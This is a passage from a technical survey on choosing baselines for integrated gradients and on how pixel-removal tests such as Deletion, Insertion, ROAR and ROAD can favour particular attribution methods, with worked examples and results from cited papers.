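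Setting all three values to zero gives an unstable equilibrium that the system never visits. The mean state lies between the lobes, and Higgs and colleagues warn that a mean state may also never occur, especially in larger systems. Some Shapley methods use random combinations of values, which typically break the relationships between the variables. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest that the seasonal average, a reference forecast or another simulation could each be appropriate.

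With the mean as the baseline, IG treated the two lobes roughly alike. When the baseline was instead a state at the far edge of the left lobe, attributions were near zero for nearby states and grew towards the right lobe. The researchers conclude that "neither picture is wrong", because only the question had changed.

They could also compute explanations directly from the physics, without the network, because the equations are known. Even then, they needed a separate reference for each family of methods. So knowing exactly how a system works does not settle which baseline to use.

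### What leakage means for a stated comparison

A GANMEX baseline deliberately leaks almost everything about the input. The comparison holds constant whatever the input and the baseline share. On the contrastive view, an input-dependent baseline is therefore acceptable if the user knows what it is, but it misleads a user who takes it for an absence of information.

Using the Maximum Distance baseline means asking why the network gives an image its score rather than the score it gives to the image's eight-colour negative. Few users would ask this, but the comparison may interest someone who wants to know whether a network recognises shapes regardless of brightness.

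The Blurred baseline fits a more useful question: how much does fine detail add to the score the network already gives a blurred copy? In the running example with σ = 20, it added only 0.09 out of 0.85, which correctly shows that the model barely needs fine detail. The question is incomplete without σ, because σ determines which detail the blur removes.

### Questions without a rival

A doctor who asks what a network used to diagnose a disease may have no other scan in mind for comparison. A contrastive map can also hide evidence the network uses. If the baseline for the husky classifier shows another breed in the same snow, the snow gets zero attribution, and the user doesn't see that the classifier relies on it.

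The reply from psychology is that "why?" usually implies a contrast, even if nobody states it. This is plausible for surprising predictions, but an auditor who wants a list of everything the network uses is not asking about a surprise. Higgs and colleagues point out that the gradient alone needs no baseline. But the gradient does not divide the prediction among the input features, and it can be badly misleading, as in the reflex camera example.

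Some supporters of chosen comparisons still accept uninformative baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend several baselines for predicting quantities such as temperature, but think that one baseline without information "should suffice" for classification, because the classes already supply the alternatives. Shih and colleagues' results count against this, since naming a rival class hardly changed their zero-baseline maps. In the running example, too, black and white baselines both left a two-class model undecided but produced very different maps. The classes determine which outputs to compare, but the baseline input still has to be chosen. Shih and colleagues also concede that, when there are many classes, they have no way to explain "why this class?" without naming a rival.

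### Picking the comparison to get the answer

Free choice also lets an analyst select a convenient explanation. Merrick and Taly describe a model that recommends applicants to a removals company only if they are men and good at lifting. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, this is the product model x_1 · x_2 from the first section. IG then explains the recommendation of a man who lifts well as follows:

| Baseline applicant | Output at the baseline | Attribution to being male | Attribution to lifting |
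|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A company that wanted to hide the discrimination could choose the baseline in the second row. All three baselines give an output of zero, so publishing f(x') alone would not reveal which one the company used.

Researchers can also choose a baseline to improve a test score. Kim and colleagues measured IG's DiffID score on ResNet18 with three baselines and got 0.156 for black, 0.272 for the mean colour and 0.304 for a blurred copy. Their own method, Spectral IG, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345, and they count this stability as an advantage. But on the contrastive view, the maps themselves should change with the baseline, because each baseline defines a different comparison.

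### Rules for reporting baselines

Several papers from 2026 respond to the charge that baselines are arbitrary by recommending that researchers make their choice explicit. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. Their ten-item checklist covers the baseline (or, if there are many, their distribution and the number of samples), the output that the attributions explain, and whether the map shows signed or absolute values. Yet they also call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and consider a blurred or mean image more appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that different baselines are for different questions.

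Higgs and colleagues want researchers to derive the baseline from the scientific question, justify it and report it with every attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues add that anyone comparing attribution methods should give them all the same baseline. Otherwise, attributions that address different questions can look like a disagreement between methods.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, print the baseline's output beside each map. They explain an object detector, which returns a box and a class score for each object it finds. It returns these even for a black image, which therefore does not satisfy the rule that a baseline should score near zero. They let users choose any input as the baseline and interpret the map as explaining the change in output from the baseline to the image being explained.

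When users want to explain only the image itself, however, Cui and Fan return to a black baseline, arguing that subtracting black leaves the image unchanged. This again assumes that black means absence, which is doubtful because standard ImageNet preprocessing subtracts an average colour, so a black pixel does not reach the network as zero.

*FRInGe* calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail". Its method always targets a uniform prediction, which restricts the analyst more than a reporting rule does, although the analyst still has some choice in the search settings.

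Reporting the baseline lets readers see which comparison the analyst made, but not which others the analyst tried and discarded. Computing attributions for many references and examining their spread, as Merrick and Taly do, is a partial safeguard. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average attribution because positive and negative values cancelled, but it was the most important feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. In the hiring example, the same practice would show all three rows.

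## How baselines are tested, and what the tests assume

Even when researchers state their baseline, readers need a way to tell whether the resulting map describes the network correctly. The obvious check, whether the map highlights the object in the photograph, can lead them to choose the wrong map, as Sturmfels and colleagues show with an example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

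### A map can look right and be wrong

Researchers altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner identified the digit. For the digit y, they set the brightness to 255 × y/9, so the patch was black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy.

They then compared two maps. An edge detector followed by smoothing, which doesn't use the network, neatly traced the digit. Expected gradients, with training images as baselines, marked the patch. By removing the patch from the test images, the researchers confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Most people would still prefer the edge map, because they would use the digit's shape themselves.

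The choice of baseline matters here too. The patch is black in every image of a 0, so IG with a black baseline would have given it no attribution there.

Sturmfels and colleagues used a similar approach to challenge the random-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to IG. A method fails that test if its maps for a trained and a random network look alike. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise across each digit and made the intensity of the noise encode the label. Expected gradients produced matching maps for a random network and for one with over 99% accuracy. The trained network did use pixels all over the image, so the matching maps did not mean that the method was insensitive to its weights.

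### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

An ablation test replaces human judgement with the network's own response. It usually works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their attribution.
2. Replace the top few percent with values that are meant to carry no information, such as an average colour.
3. Run the altered image through the network and record its output for the original class.
4. Repeat with a larger share of the pixels, and average the results over many images.

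If a network's confidence in "goldfinch" falls from 95% to 60% after the test replaces the 10% of pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, those pixels seem to have mattered. The map whose ranking makes the confidence fall fastest gets the best score.

In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues used this test to compare baselines on Inception V4, with 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. They replaced pixels with either a mean value or blurred versions of them (σ = 20). Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, matching the best baselines.

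Neighbouring pixels reveal a lot about a removed pixel, so the researchers also tried blanking out a whole box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. This is probably because the object tends to be in the middle of a photograph, which is also where the centre of mass of random noise falls.

The comparison used the same number of samples for every baseline, although constant baselines need fewer, so it did not account for differences in computation. The paper also raises the possibility, without testing it, that a uniform noise baseline would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

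### The replacement value favours a matching baseline

The running example suggests that a match helps. The model f = max(0, b − o) outputs 0.85 for a dark object (o = 0.05) on a bright background (b = 0.9). The table shows the output after the test replaces one of the two features.

| Replacement | Output without the object | Output without the background | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
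| Black | 0.90 | 0 | background |
| Mid-grey | 0.40 | 0.45 | object |
| White | 0 | 0.95 | object |

In every row, IG with a baseline that matches the test's replacement gives the highest rank to the feature that is better to remove first. The black baseline gives nearly all the attribution to the background, so its map scores best if the test replaces removed pixels with black. If the test replaces them with white, the same map scores worst, because removing the background raises the output to 0.95. With the Maximum Distance baseline as the replacement, removing either feature brings the output to zero, so the test can't separate the maps.

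For linear models, we can prove that a matching baseline always wins. Picard and colleagues analyse a common ablation score called Deletion, which adds up the model's outputs as the test replaces one feature after another. A lower score is better. Let u_j be the feature that the test replaces at step j, r its replacement value and d the number of features. For a linear model with weights w, the score is

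$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\,w_{u_j}\big(x_{u_j} - r_{u_j}\big)$$

The feature replaced first is missing from all d altered images, and each later feature is missing from one fewer. The score is therefore lowest when features are replaced in decreasing order of w_i(x_i − r_i). This quantity is exactly feature i's IG attribution when r is the baseline. So for a linear model, whichever IG baseline matches the replacement would get the best possible Deletion score.

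This casts doubt on the 2020 comparison, because the three baselines that did well may have done so by resembling the pixel replacements used in the tests. The Blurred baseline and the blur replacement both used σ = 20, so they were the same image. In a linear model, averaging over training images gives the same map as using their mean as the baseline, and that map would be ideal for a test that replaces pixels with the mean. Uniform noise acts like mid-grey, which is close to the average colour of ImageNet photographs. Inception V4 is far from linear, so this is only a possible explanation.

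### The zero and noise propositions

Picard and colleagues prove two results of this kind. In the first, the test sets removed features to zero. The best ranking then follows w_i x_i, and four methods produce it:

- IG with a zero baseline
- the gradient multiplied by the input
- occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the change
- RISE, which averages the model's outputs over many random masks

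In the second, the test adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. This raises the output by w_i/2 on average, whatever the feature's value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, since both return the weights of a linear model.

That conclusion seems to have the wrong sign. Adding positive noise to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, and a good Deletion score requires a low output. The features with the smallest weights should therefore be ranked first, but the gradient ranks them last. The experiments also differ from the proof in that the noise overwrites a pixel instead of being added to it. On average, overwriting has the same effect on a linear model as replacing the pixel with mid-grey.

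The model x_1 + 3x_2 shows the differences. Its output at the input (0.9, 0.4) is 2.1, and the table gives the average output after each kind of removal.

| How the test removes a feature | Output after removing x_1 | Output after removing x_2 | Best to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 1.2 | 0.9 | x_2 |
| Overwrites it with noise | 1.7 | 2.4 | x_1 |
| Adds noise to it | 2.6 | 3.6 | x_1 |

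The sign error doesn't affect the main point of the two propositions, which is that the replacement determines which attribution method scores best, even for a model this simple whose workings are fully known.

### Rankings on image networks

The same thing happens with large networks. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 by their Deletion scores, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. When they repeated the ranking with different replacements, the order of the methods changed considerably. A researcher could therefore make a preferred method look better by choosing a convenient replacement.

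They also examined Insertion, which starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. On the ResNet50, the Insertion rankings were much more stable.

Their explanation for this stability is not reassuring. About 80% of the Insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution (OOD) for the network, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images close to the training data. Because Insertion starts from an image unlike the training data, they think it mainly rewards methods that quickly restore something familiar, and so depends heavily on how the network handles OOD images. The Insertion rankings were also less stable on a vision transformer.

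Picard and colleagues computed the Insertion score minus the Deletion score, a difference that might cancel such biases, for 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements. The rankings still changed with the replacement. Earlier researchers had proposed this difference under the name Symmetric Relevance Gain and found that it made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues attribute that finding to a choice of replacements that removed little information.

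DiffID, the main score in the paper on Spectral IG, is also Insertion minus Deletion. Kim and colleagues say the subtraction cancels distributional biases, but Picard and colleagues' results suggest it cancels them only partly.

Picard and colleagues' remedy is to replace pixels with the zero-feature baseline. Each network then has one fixed replacement, so researchers cannot choose a convenient one, but for a linear model the test would still favour IG with that same baseline.

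### Tan's scores for the Maximum Distance baseline

Tan objects to ordinary ablation tests for a different reason. They assume that a drop in the class score means a loss of information, but a very low score for "goldfinch" may only mean that the network detects something else. Tan searched for valid inputs with the lowest possible class score and found many that scored lower than the usual replacements.

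Tan's test therefore replaces the positively scored pixels with those of the maximum entropy baseline, an input for which the model's prediction is as uncertain as possible, and measures how much less certain the prediction becomes. The table shows the mean scores of IG maps, where higher is better. The first two networks classify MNIST digits, and ResNet18 classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

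| Baseline | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| Maximum Distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Average of training images | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
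| Maximum entropy, single shade | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The Maximum Distance baseline did worst on both MNIST networks, and Tan attributes this to the baseline leaking information about the image. The other results don't support leakage as the whole explanation. The Blurred baseline also retains much of the image, yet on the fully connected network it scored the same as the average of the training images, which contains nothing specific to the image being explained. White and uniform noise contain no information about the digit, but both did clearly worse than blur.

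Colour is probably part of the cause. Most of an MNIST image is black, and the Maximum Distance baseline turns all of that white, so it matches the white baseline over most of the image and gives the empty background the same large difference factor. Leakage may explain why it did even worse than the white baseline, but another possible explanation is that a negative of a digit is unlike anything in the training data.

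On ResNet18, the Maximum Distance and Blurred baselines tied at 0.379, 0.004 behind the zero baseline. The scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so with 1,000 images this gap could easily be chance. If leakage alone caused the poor MNIST results, we would expect the two baselines to do clearly worse than zero here too.

Giving each image the Maximum Distance baseline of a different image would be one way to separate these causes. The baseline would be just as unusual an input for the network but would reveal nothing about the image being explained. The comparison would be imperfect, because some pixels would match their baseline values and lose their attribution.

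The test also favours the maximum entropy baseline in two ways. It uses that baseline as the replacement, so if the model were linear and the score were based on its output, no map could beat the IG map computed with the same baseline. It also measures success by entropy, which is what Tan's search maximises. Despite these advantages, the full version of the baseline did worse than zero and blur on the convolutional network, and Gaussian noise did slightly better on ResNet18. Its lead on the fully connected network is therefore weak evidence that it is a better baseline in general.

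### Results on tabular data

Haug and colleagues tested baselines on five tabular datasets, including sensor readings, credit card transactions and emails. They ranked features with IG and three related attribution methods, replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise, and measured the drop in the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for rare classes. They chose a network with only one hidden layer because deeper networks tend to compensate for noisy input, which would have hidden the effect.

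Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines, and an average over training examples, did better than the Maximum Distance and uniform baselines. No baseline was best everywhere, and on the credit card data they all did equally well.

Uniform noise was among the best baselines in the 2020 image comparison, but that success didn't carry over to tables. One reason may be that a few extreme values can stretch a column's range, so that most uniform draws are larger than almost any value in the data. Merrick and Taly's capital gains example has the same problem.

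The constant baseline's good results may depend on how the data was rescaled. The researchers had rescaled the numerical columns to have a mean of zero, so if the constant was zero, as in their main example, it was the average of each numerical column. That would help explain why it did about as well as the average over training examples. The result wouldn't justify using zero on data without this rescaling.

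### Retraining the network after the removal

When an ablation test blanks out part of an image, the output may fall because the test removed important evidence or because the network has never seen images with blanks. Sara Hooker and colleagues designed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to separate these causes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe the procedure:

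1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in all of these images with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the score.

The new network is trained on many inputs with blanks, so blanks are no longer unfamiliar to it, and it can learn that the replacement value carries no information. This weakens two of the main objections to ordinary ablation tests. But ROAR assumes that the original network also used whatever information the new network needs.

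Sturmfels and colleagues explain how ROAR can fail. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first feature highest, so ROAR removes it. The new model then learns to use the second feature and does just as well, so the correct map gets a poor score.

ROAR can score a wrong map above the correct one. In a simplified version of a counterexample by Song and colleagues, images have two random pixels and the label is the colour of the first. A badly trained model relies on the second pixel, so the correct map ranks that pixel highest. Removing it leaves the first pixel in place, so the new network reaches 100% accuracy, the worst possible score for the map. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest, regardless of the model, gets the best possible score, because the new network can then only guess.

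The shape of the removed area also affects accuracy. Song and colleagues compared removing randomly scattered pixels from bird photographs with removing one random rectangle of the same total size. Neither choice uses any information about the network. With half of the image removed, the retrained network's accuracy was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. The network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbors, but it can't recover a missing head or wing.

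ROAR therefore gives better scores to smooth maps, which remove pixels in clumps. When Song and colleagues slightly blurred the attribution maps, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, although it may make existing information easier to use by removing speckle. So averaging over many noise baselines could improve the ROAR score simply because the average map is less grainy.

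### When the gaps give away the class

Retraining can also give a good map a bad score. Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side for one class and the right side for the other. The retrained network can then classify the images by the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high, which lowers the map's score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label.

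This leak comes from where the test removes pixels, so it occurs even if the replacement is plain black. It differs from the leakage of the Maximum Distance and Blurred baselines.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split what an altered image x' reveals about the class C into three parts. M is the mask, which records only the positions of the removed pixels, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

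$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate the new network can become. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of the mask's information that the altered image hides. If the test fills the removed pixels with one fixed colour, a network can easily detect where they are, so almost none of the mask's information is hidden and that information distorts the score.

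Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images from the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from one variant of IG, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

The RemOve And Debias (ROAD) test makes removed pixels harder for a network to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, in which the four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal neighbours 1/12 each. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that the network can't detect the averages.

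To see whether ROAD's replacement made the scores more consistent, the researchers ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A sound test should give similar rankings both ways. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). With ROAD's replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61.

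The new replacement also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one attribution method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Consistent rankings can still share a bias. ROAD fills a gap with the colours around it, so it would largely restore the snow that the husky classifier relies on. The filled area also resembles a blurred copy of the image, which may give blur-based maps the same advantage as in the 2020 comparison. Blurring the attribution maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, so smooth maps still score better. ROAD works only for images because it relies on neighbouring pixels having similar colours.

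Researchers now often report several of these tests together. In 2026, Kim and colleagues used Insertion, Deletion, ROAR and ROAD, and added measures that don't alter the image. One of these, the Pointing Game, checks whether the highest-ranked point lies on the object. On ResNet18, Spectral IG passed this check for 68% of the images and ordinary IG for 56%. The Pointing Game needs no replacement value, but it assumes that the network relies on the object. On the altered MNIST digits, a map that correctly marked the corner patch would fail the check, while the edge detector would pass.
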